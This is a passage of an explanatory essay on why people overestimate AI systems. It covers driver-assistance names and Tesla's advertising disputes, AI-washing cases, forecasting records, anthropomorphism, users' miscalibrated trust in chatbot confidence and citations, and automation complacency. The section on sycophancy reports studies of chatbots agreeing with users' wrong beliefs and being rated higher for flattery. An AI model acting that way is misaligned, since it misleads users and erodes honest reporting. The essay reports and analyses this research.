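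Paying people for accurate predictions would be a better test, because a polite but inaccurate answer would then cost them money. None of the papers on the sham-AI experiments mentions doing this. Until someone does, we can be fairly confident that descriptions of an AI raise the expectations people state, but less sure how firmly people hold those expectations.

### Products that people can test for themselves

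Participants in a laboratory also have unusual reasons to believe what they are told about an AI. A university researcher vouches for the system, sometimes with sensors and staged technical problems, and they have an hour or less to discover the truth. Buyers may distrust the advertising from the start, and they can use the product for months, read reviews and return it. The ratings of ELIZA suggest that people who use a bad enough system can quickly stop believing its description.

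But long use helps only if it provides the right comparison. Each student clicked 675 times, including 225 times with the plain mouse, and most still thought they had noticed the AI. Several wondered whether practice was the real reason, but none suspected deception. A buyer who leaves the AI feature on never sees how she would do without it. If she gets faster over the first few weeks, she can easily credit the AI for improvement that came from practice.

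Placebo effects can also turn out smaller when retested, as Hsu and colleagues found with controls that had no effect on a social media feed. No study described here followed buyers of a falsely labelled product over weeks or months, so these studies don't show how long the raised expectations last outside the laboratory. A buyer could check whether a feature helps her by timing her work while someone else switches it on and off without telling her. Few people will do this, and von Felten and colleagues suggest that consumer protection agencies could instead require companies to back up their AI claims with independent tests.

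## How names, advertising and predictions shape beliefs about AI

Outside the laboratory, people often first learn about an AI system from its name, an advertisement or a news story. Driver assistance is the best-studied example. Many new cars can keep to their lane and hold a set distance from the car ahead. Engineers call a system that does both "Level 2", on a scale from 0 (the human does everything) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2 the driver still has to watch the road constantly. Carmakers have sold such systems under names ranging from the modest "Driving Assistant Plus" to the bold "Autopilot".

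### What drivers infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tested what people infer from the names alone. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports its 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers. Each driver heard two of five product names, picked at random, and said which behaviours would be safe while the system was on. The interviewers didn't name the carmaker or describe what the system did.

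In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of drivers asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. Autopilot also had the highest share of drivers who thought each of the other behaviours in the survey would be safe, including texting and reading a book. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

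About 800 drivers judged each name, so a 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference, but the meaning of the word "autopilot" may not be the only reason. Some drivers probably recognized Tesla's product and remembered what they had heard about it.

People also learned little from the names about how the systems differed. Four of the five systems warned drivers who let go of the wheel. The fifth, Cadillac's Super Cruise, used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead. "Hands off" was therefore a better answer for Super Cruise than for Autopilot, but fewer people gave it for Super Cruise.

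IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a later survey of people who use these systems in their own cars. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that the system made it safe to do something that would be unsafe with it off, and users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were the least likely. IIHS suspects that design and marketing contributed, since Super Cruise commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. But these people had chosen their own cars, and most of the Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, so the survey can't separate the effect of advertising from differences between the people who buy each car.

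### Why experience may not correct the belief

People hear a heavily advertised name many times, and repetition by itself can make a claim more believable. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate plausible trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students found the statements that appeared every time increasingly credible, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated its size at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. These experiments mostly used trivia, so we can't infer from them how much repetition strengthens beliefs about a car.

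When dangerous failures are rare, a driver can infer less from a good record than she might think. If each trip has the same chance, p, of a dangerous failure, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 500 uneventful trips, she can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 500, or 1 in 167. A system that failed dangerously once every 200 trips on average would be appalling, but she would still have an 8% chance of seeing no dangerous failure in 500 trips.

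A driver may also miss failures. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with a Level 2 system and asked what the system was doing. Most struggled to understand the display when the car ahead was too far away for the system to detect, even if they had been taught what the icons meant. Most of those without training also struggled to tell when the lane-centering had switched itself off. Training helped people notice this, though they often still couldn't say why it had happened.

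### California's case against Tesla's marketing

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of advertising its cars as more autonomous than they were. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that, from May 2021, Tesla's marketing used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV says the cars couldn't drive autonomously then and still can't.

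Tesla failed to get the California DMV's false advertising case dismissed in 2024 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla on both names. According to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, the judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous and said a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car didn't need constant attention. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

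The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By February 17, 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

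Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company argues that the DMV showed no evidence that California consumers were actually confused. It adds that no one can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that they need supervision.

The telephone survey only partly answers that argument. It shows that the name "Autopilot" leads people who have heard nothing else to overestimate the system, but most of them had never driven such a car or read its warnings. To measure the name's effect on buyers, researchers would have to vary the name while keeping the car and the warnings the same. Tesla has unintentionally come close to doing this. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company began calling the system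 "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while keeping the old name in the United States. Comparing owners' beliefs on the two continents would be informative but not conclusive, because the version that Dutch regulators approved is more restricted than the American one.

California buyers have separately sued Tesla over a promise that was even harder to check. Tesla's website said that cars sold from October 2016 onwards had the hardware needed for full self-driving, and the buyers say this persuaded them to pay extra for software that doesn't work. Tesla denies their claims. In October 2026 an appeals court ruled that they couldn't sue as a group because there was no proof that all of them had seen the statement (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false. The buyers have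 asked the full court to let the group claims go ahead, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

### Two cases of AI washing

Tesla's system drives the car under supervision, but in some cases of AI washing, the gap between the claim and the product is much wider. The term "AI washing" comes from "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how good a product is for the environment.

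One example is Presto Automation, an American company that sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, announced that it had settled charges against the company. According to the SEC (2025), Presto had made misleading claims about the product in public statements and official filings.

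Presto said that the system eliminated human order taking. But the first version needed a person to enter every order, and a more advanced version needed a person for about 70% of orders in the second half of 2023, according to passages of the SEC order quoted by Cooley PubCo (2025), a law firm's blog. These people worked off site, mainly in the Philippines and India. Presto also reported that around 95% of orders went through without intervention. According to the SEC order, this figure counted only intervention by restaurant staff, not by the remote workers.

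An investor who thought the AI handled 95% of orders by itself would have overestimated the later version's share by at least 65 percentage points. This is an error about who did the work. The burgers may well have arrived as ordered, so a customer at the window had no way to notice that a person in Manila had typed in the order.

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In a 2025 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. By that figure, anyone who believed the advertisement and used the detector on such text would have overestimated its accuracy by 45 percentage points. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado said it had used a wide range of material, including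 blog posts.

Workado's customers had little occasion to check its detector's accuracy, because people use a detector when they don't know who wrote something and so don't learn whether its answer is right. They could have tested it easily on ten texts of known origin. A detector that is right 98% of the time gets all ten right in about 82% of such tests, while one that is right 53% of the time does so in about 0.2%. Under the final order, the FTC requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any such accuracy claim when it makes it.

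Both cases ended in settlements, not trials. The agencies' accounts describe the claims but don't measure how many investors or customers believed the figures.

### Promises that arrive before the product

Companies can raise money on claims about AI long before anyone can test them. American prosecutors allege that Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that its AI completed purchases without human help. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the AI completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center did the work. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes his case as the first of its kind to head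 towards trial instead of a settlement.

Sociologists have studied the effects of sincere promises about technology. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Mads Borup, Harro van Lente and colleagues (2006) argue that expectations help get a technology built. A researcher or founder describes what a technology will do. Funders who find this credible provide money, and other firms and laboratories join in because they don't want to be left behind. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the developers have taken money to deliver what they described and people outside the project start to plan around it.

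This process can make a prediction come true. The usual example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers began to treat the trend as a schedule. Each company invested enough to keep up because it expected its rivals to do the same, and the doubling continued for decades.

A promise's influence has to be judged separately from its truth. Moore's prediction was very influential and turned out to be right, partly because of that influence. If the prosecutors are correct, Nate's promise raised $40 million without becoming true. The amount an AI company has raised shows what its investors expect, but it is poor evidence of what the company's product can do today.

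The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the engineers of nuclear missile guidance, proposed a "certainty trough" to describe who is most certain about a technology. The people who build it have doubts because they know its weak points. People who are committed to it but don't build it, such as managers and buyers, are the most certain. Outsiders who favour another technology also have doubts. If this holds for AI, the people who overrate a system most should be those who have committed to it without seeing how it was made. However, the pattern comes from case studies, and it doesn't show how confident each group should have been.

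### When a warning works like an advertisement

In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, argued that many critics of AI describe it as powerful, just as its promoters do. He called this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Such critics accept a company's account of its technology but describe the resulting transformation as terrible instead of wonderful. Readers who are frightened by this criticism still come to believe the company's claim that the product works.

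One idea Vinsel criticizes is that social media companies can control how their users behave. It sounds like an accusation and is also more or less what the companies tell advertisers. Vinsel borrows the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have because they would mean the technology had succeeded. He thinks these worries draw attention away from duller, more real problems.

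Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a related case about AI in *The AI Con* (2025). They treat people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of extinction as two sides of one movement, since both assume that enormously powerful machines are coming. They argue that such predictions help AI companies look important and present themselves as the responsible people to manage the danger. They also argue that the predictions divert attention from harm from existing systems, for instance to workers and people under surveillance. They go further than Vinsel by arguing that "AI" is itself a marketing term, and that language models produce plausible text without understanding it.

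In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. The decision got the model far more press than its abilities would have. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

But the argument makes two empirical claims: that warnings raise people's opinion of what AI can do, and that they crowd out concern about present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the second in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, those who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the distraction claim among the public, though legislators, who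 have limited time, might respond differently. The experiments didn't measure whether the warnings made AI seem more capable, which matters most for overestimating AI. That claim is plausible, because descriptions of an AI easily raise expectations of it, but it needs its own test.

### What a speaker's interest does and doesn't show

A warning that helps a company sell its product may still be accurate. A drug company profits from saying that its drug is strong, for example, and sometimes the claim is true. The company's interest is a reason to give its statement less weight, but not to believe the opposite.

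A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can do some dangerous task. The company says that it can. Because the claim attracts investors, the company would say so with a probability of 90% if it were true and 80% if it weren't. The chance that the claim is true is now

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 32.5%

The announcement has raised the estimate only slightly. Now suppose an outside group gives the model a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time. If the model passes, the same formula raises the estimate from 30% to 88.5%, whatever anyone's motives were.

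Vinsel could accept all of this, because his complaint is largely that critics repeat claims nobody has checked, and the remedy is to check them. Bender and Hanna's position is easier to challenge because they also say what language models can't do, and those claims can be tested just as a company's boasts can. GPT-5's near-perfect score on new LSAT questions is hard to reconcile with the view that impressive results are mostly hype. A person deciding whether to rely on the model's answers to LSAT questions mainly needs to know how often they are right, even if, as Bender and Hanna could reply, a high score may not show understanding.

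Sellers also have a duty to measure how well their AI performs. In its case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", the FTC objected that the company had never tested whether its chatbot was as good as a lawyer. The case didn't depend on showing that the chatbot gave worse advice.

### Forecasters who expected too little

The best records of what careful people expected from AI suggest that they underestimated its progress, which is evidence against hype being the main influence on beliefs about AI.

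In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 80 experts in fields such as AI and biology. Several questions were about how soon AI would reach particular results. The institute scored those predictions three years later in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

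| What AI systems did | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Progress on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Progress on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

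A well-calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 2.3% chance will see about one in 43 of them happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence of a mistake. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not four times as strong, because the same general advance in language models was behind all of them. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how fast carbon capture would grow.

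An earlier contest had a similar result. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned predictions from professional forecasters. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), his account of the outcome, reports that the forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, but slightly overestimated it on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

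Most of the questions in both contests were about benchmarks, where scores go out of date quickly and AI has improved fastest. Predictions about products in the open world have often been too optimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. A person can therefore overestimate the system in their own car while greatly underestimating next year's benchmark scores.

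In the tournament, AI experts' forecasts were closer to what happened than superforecasters' were on all four questions. The experts have more reason to believe in the field, but someone who discounted their answers for that reason would have made less accurate predictions.

Experts in other fields can be out of date even about existing AI. In another study by the institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when an AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The median expert thought this would happen after 2030. When the researchers gave models the test, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the team.

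## How an AI's manner makes it seem more capable

Even people who have never seen a chatbot advertised form an opinion of its ability from the way it writes. The classic example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for a keyword, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the rest of the sentence into a ready-made reply. If a user typed "I am sad about my exam", the reply might be "How long have you been sad about your exam?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on".

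Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a therapist because users would make sense of its replies themselves. If a therapist hears about a boat trip and says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. She may only have wanted privacy, and he never measured what users believed. The low ratings for ELIZA in the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues also suggest that people today are harder to impress.

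### Feeling, planning and being good at a task

People can mean different things when they credit a machine with a mind. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had more than 2,000 people compare the minds of various characters, including a baby, a dog and a robot. Their answers varied along two main dimensions: experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain or joy) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). The robot scored in the middle for agency and close to zero for experience. Competence is separate from both, since a pocket calculator is good at arithmetic without feeling or planning anything.

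*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which most participants thought there was at least some chance that ChatGPT was conscious, and frequent users thought it more likely. It also cites a study by Kang and colleagues, who found that chatbot text seems more conscious if it contains self-reflection or expressions of emotion. A designer can add or remove such sentences with a single instruction, so they are weak evidence of what the system is like inside.

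Survey answers may also exaggerate what people believe. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Afterwards, 75% rated it as at least somewhat conscious and 90% as at least somewhat intelligent. But when asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while about 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% the speed of the replies. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) adds that the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" can express several different attitudes, so someone who says it may not literally believe it.

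Believing that a chatbot has feelings doesn't seem to make people rely on it more. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants answered general-knowledge questions and could change their answers after seeing ChatGPT's advice. When the advice differed from their answer, they switched 58% of the time. People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent tended to switch more, while those who credited it with more feeling switched, if anything, less. These are correlations. The study also notes that perceived feelings may matter more for advice about relationships or mental health.

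### Human-like features and trust

A 2014 experiment suggested that human-like features can make a machine seem more competent. Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a self-driving car, and some rode in a self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. Those who rode with Iris trusted the car more to drive competently than those whose self-driving car had no human features. They also blamed their own car less when another driver caused an accident. Both self-driving cars drove the same way, so the extra trust didn't reflect any difference in ability.

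The second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 2,400 people in six countries, had a different result. One version of the chatbot had a human name, an informal tone, varying reply times and a warm manner, while another had a robot emoji and kept to neutral facts. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. People rated the first version about 0.4 points more human-like than the second on a 5-point scale, but not reliably more intelligent, competent or conscious.

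Participants also decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game with real stakes. They entrusted practically the same amount to both versions, and the study was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. However, they sent more messages to the human-like version. The effect on trust may vary by country. Brazilians, for instance, reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the versions. But only about 100 people per country used each version, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory.

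Differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. Iris had a voice and controlled a moving car, while the chatbot typed messages about everyday topics such as food, where people have little reason to care how competent it is. Both versions of the chatbot also wrote fluent sentences. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a human-like writing style did more than a human name or photo to make an AI seem human, so adding a name and some warmth may make little difference to people already reading fluent prose.

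### When fluency is a good sign

*Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust, argues that people take fluency, politeness and responsiveness as signs of competence. This is sometimes reasonable, because for decades programs that couldn't hold a conversation couldn't answer exam questions either. The people who rated GPT-3 as more trustworthy than ELIZA were presumably right, and they probably based their ratings partly on fluency.

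A cue is informative if it appears more often with success than with failure. Fluency can therefore help a user tell a modern language model from ELIZA, but it doesn't help them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, because nearly all of them are fluent. If 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong answers are fluent, an answer's fluency shouldn't change the user's estimate of how likely it is to be right.

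People's trust in a chatbot depends on its accuracy as well as its style. In *But it sounded confident*, participants trusted a chatbot's inaccurate medical advice substantially less than its accurate advice. Participants who rated their own health literacy highly were neither more nor less trusting than others.

### Confident wording and long explanations

A person's confident tone is some evidence that they are right, because people usually have some idea of how sure they are. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, warns that a chatbot's expressions of confidence may be less closely related to accuracy.

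A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this "model confidence" is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users miss as a result. They had 301 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 (an older Google model), and trivia for GPT-4o mini.

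The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination. For calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps. Discrimination was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

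| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: users, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: users, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination: model confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: users, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: users, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

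With ordinary explanations, users generally overrated the models and were only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at this than people who didn't.

Some of the overrating may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the study, so someone who expected 85% would have been accurate about the larger set and 22 points too high in the study. This can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 got about half the questions right in both sets, and its users had the largest calibration error. All three models are now old, and the same confidence would be closer to the truth for a more accurate model.

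To test the effect of wording and length, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 of the participants explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Users' confidence closely followed the certainty of the wording. Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also inspired more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which inspired more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Yet users were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) than with bare statements (0.57).

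The researchers had varied the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" often introduced a doubtful answer. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, they kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" matched confidence from there up to 75%, and "sure" matched anything higher. Users' calibration and discrimination were both better among these ratings (see the "matched wording" rows).

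This was a simulation, and no one used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results. But even when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was lower (0.20) and discrimination higher (0.65) than with ordinary explanations.

Matched wording did not help participants answer the exam questions themselves, because most didn't know the subjects. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the correct answer.

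Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the problem. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Training could therefore make explanations more convincing without making the answers more accurate.

### Explanations and citations

A system's explanations can hide its limits from users, even though they are meant to help users notice them. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people used a system that answers questions about pictures. In one condition, the researchers removed the colours from the pictures the system received, so it could not detect them. Participants who read the system's explanations rated both its competence and its impaired abilities higher than participants who saw no explanations did.

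Sources should work better than explanations, because a user can check them. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people at a London university use Copilot, the chatbot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Participants knew chatbots make things up and said they would check anything important. But when an answer came with citations, most took the citations as enough and didn't open the links.

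One participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and assumed that a cited page was reliable because it came from a British health service trust. The page turned out to be about "Sage and Thyme", a training course on talking to people in distress. The irrelevant link raised some doubt, but the participant still thought Copilot's answer was correct because it sounded logical. A model can invent a fact and also attach the wrong source to it, so a citation offers little protection unless someone opens it.

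Participants also tended to blame themselves when Copilot failed, thinking that a better prompt would have worked. Someone who blames each failure on her own wording can keep a high opinion of both the chatbot and her ability to steer it. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is.

### When a chatbot agrees with its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests in which users stated a wrong belief and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

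This makes agreement poor evidence. Suppose a user is 60% sure of an answer, and a chatbot would agree with her 95% of the time if she were right and 63.7% of the time if she were wrong. After it agrees, the chance that she is right is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.637) = 69%

If a user treats the chatbot as an independent expert who would endorse a wrong answer only 10% of the time, she will put the chance that her answer is right at 93%. She will then be too sure of her answer, and may also count the exchange as another case of the chatbot being right.

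People seem to think more highly of agreeable models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on advice about personal conflicts. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, more than 2,400 people took part. Some read a dispute and imagined themselves in it, while others talked to a model live. They rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more confident that the sycophantic model was capable and reliable.

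The comparison model in the reading experiment was polite but critical, so people may have been rewarding flattery or penalizing criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps to separate these explanations because it also tested an ordinary version of a chatbot. The ordinary version had the highest average trust, at 4.26, compared with 3.73 for an "objective" version that avoided flattery. In that study, bluntness reduced trust in the chatbot, but extra flattery didn't increase it. However, the ordinary version may already have been fairly agreeable.

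None of these ratings measures how far people overrate the model, because personal conflicts rarely have an answer that researchers can mark as correct, and some people may consider kindness part of good advice.

Flattery can also reduce users' trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants took a model's shift towards their view as proof that they had argued well, while others became suspicious. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found complaints that its praise had become meaningless. Only about 1.3% of the discussions included reports that sycophancy had damaged trust, though users who didn't notice the flattery would not have reported it.

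### What a chatbot writes about its own ability

A chatbot can also describe itself as an expert. No experiment seems to have varied only such general claims and compared users' estimates of the system's accuracy with its measured accuracy. The study by Steyvers and colleagues used similar wording, but "I am sure" is a claim about only one answer. An experimenter's description of a system can raise users' expectations, but users may respond differently to a chatbot's claims about itself.

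*The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona* tested something similar by presenting a chatbot as a doctor, a nurse or a nursing student. The chatbot's title did not significantly affect trust. But only 9 of the 71 participants distrusted the chatbot, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. The results are compatible with the odds of trusting the "doctor" being anywhere from about a seventh to five times the odds of trusting the "nurse".

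Admitting a mistake may make a chatbot seem more capable. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), about 100 participants took part, and they rated a chatbot's expertise higher when it corrected its own errors than when a web page or a human expert corrected them. Some participants saw the self-corrections as a sign of honesty. The higher ratings weren't necessarily overestimates, because noticing one's own errors is a real ability.

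### From one topic to every topic

Users have to guess from a few answers how a model will do on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) argues that a better model can therefore produce worse results. Suppose a woman has 50 arithmetic questions and 50 tax questions, and her accountant gets 90% of tax questions right. An old model gets 60% of the arithmetic questions and 20% of the tax questions right. Its arithmetic mistakes make her distrust it, so she takes the tax questions to her accountant and ends up with 30 + 45 = 75 correct answers. A new model gets all of the arithmetic questions and 30% of the tax questions right. Its arithmetic impresses her, so she asks it the tax questions too and ends up with 50 + 15 = 65 correct answers.

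Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people are more likely to generalize in this way about an AI than about a person. Their 203 participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of an AI or another person, and could earn a bonus for estimating the other's score accurately. The researchers had matched the AIs and the people for accuracy on each topic.

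Participants who received no feedback thought the AI had outscored them by 3.0 points, while those judging a person thought that person had outscored them by 0.8. Other participants saw the true scores after every set. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people, and the less accurate AIs about 0.2 points higher.

Participants also expected an AI's scores to rise and fall together across topics much more than a person's, although the real scores varied in much the same way for both. When a weak AI scored lower than they expected in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their estimates were already too low. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It can make people overrate an AI on its weak topics and underrate it on its strong ones. Participants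 noticed some differences between topics but underestimated them. The AIs were language models from before 2023, and the bias does less harm with a model that is good at nearly everything.

Seymour and colleagues summarize this finding by saying that people view AI agents as "a single, unified intelligence", which could suggest that people think all AI systems share one mind or one level of ability. Kelly and colleagues had participants judge one AI's abilities across several topics, so they didn't test that.

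The closest evidence that people judge other AIs by the behaviour of one concerns morality. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people who read about a chatbot acting immorally thought less of the morals of chatbots in general. In the first study, a human assistant's bad behaviour also affected opinions of human assistants, but in a later one the effect appeared only for AI. People might generalize about ability in the same way. For example, Seymour's participants brought prompting habits from ChatGPT and other chatbots to Copilot. That was partly reasonable, since Copilot ran on GPT-4, which was made by the same company as ChatGPT.

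## Relying on automation despite signs that it is wrong

Overrating an AI can be harmless as long as the user checks its work. But people tend to check less as a system improves, often for sensible reasons. Suppose an assistant drafts replies to customers and makes a serious mistake in one draft out of 10. If checking a draft takes two minutes and catches 80% of the mistakes, finding one mistake takes an average of 2/(0.1 × 0.8) = 25 minutes. If a new version makes one mistake in 100 drafts, finding one takes 250 minutes. An employee who finds nothing wrong for days starts to skim, and eventually she misses a mistake.

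Psychologists call this decline in monitoring "complacency". Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch noticed nearly all the failures.

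*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify.

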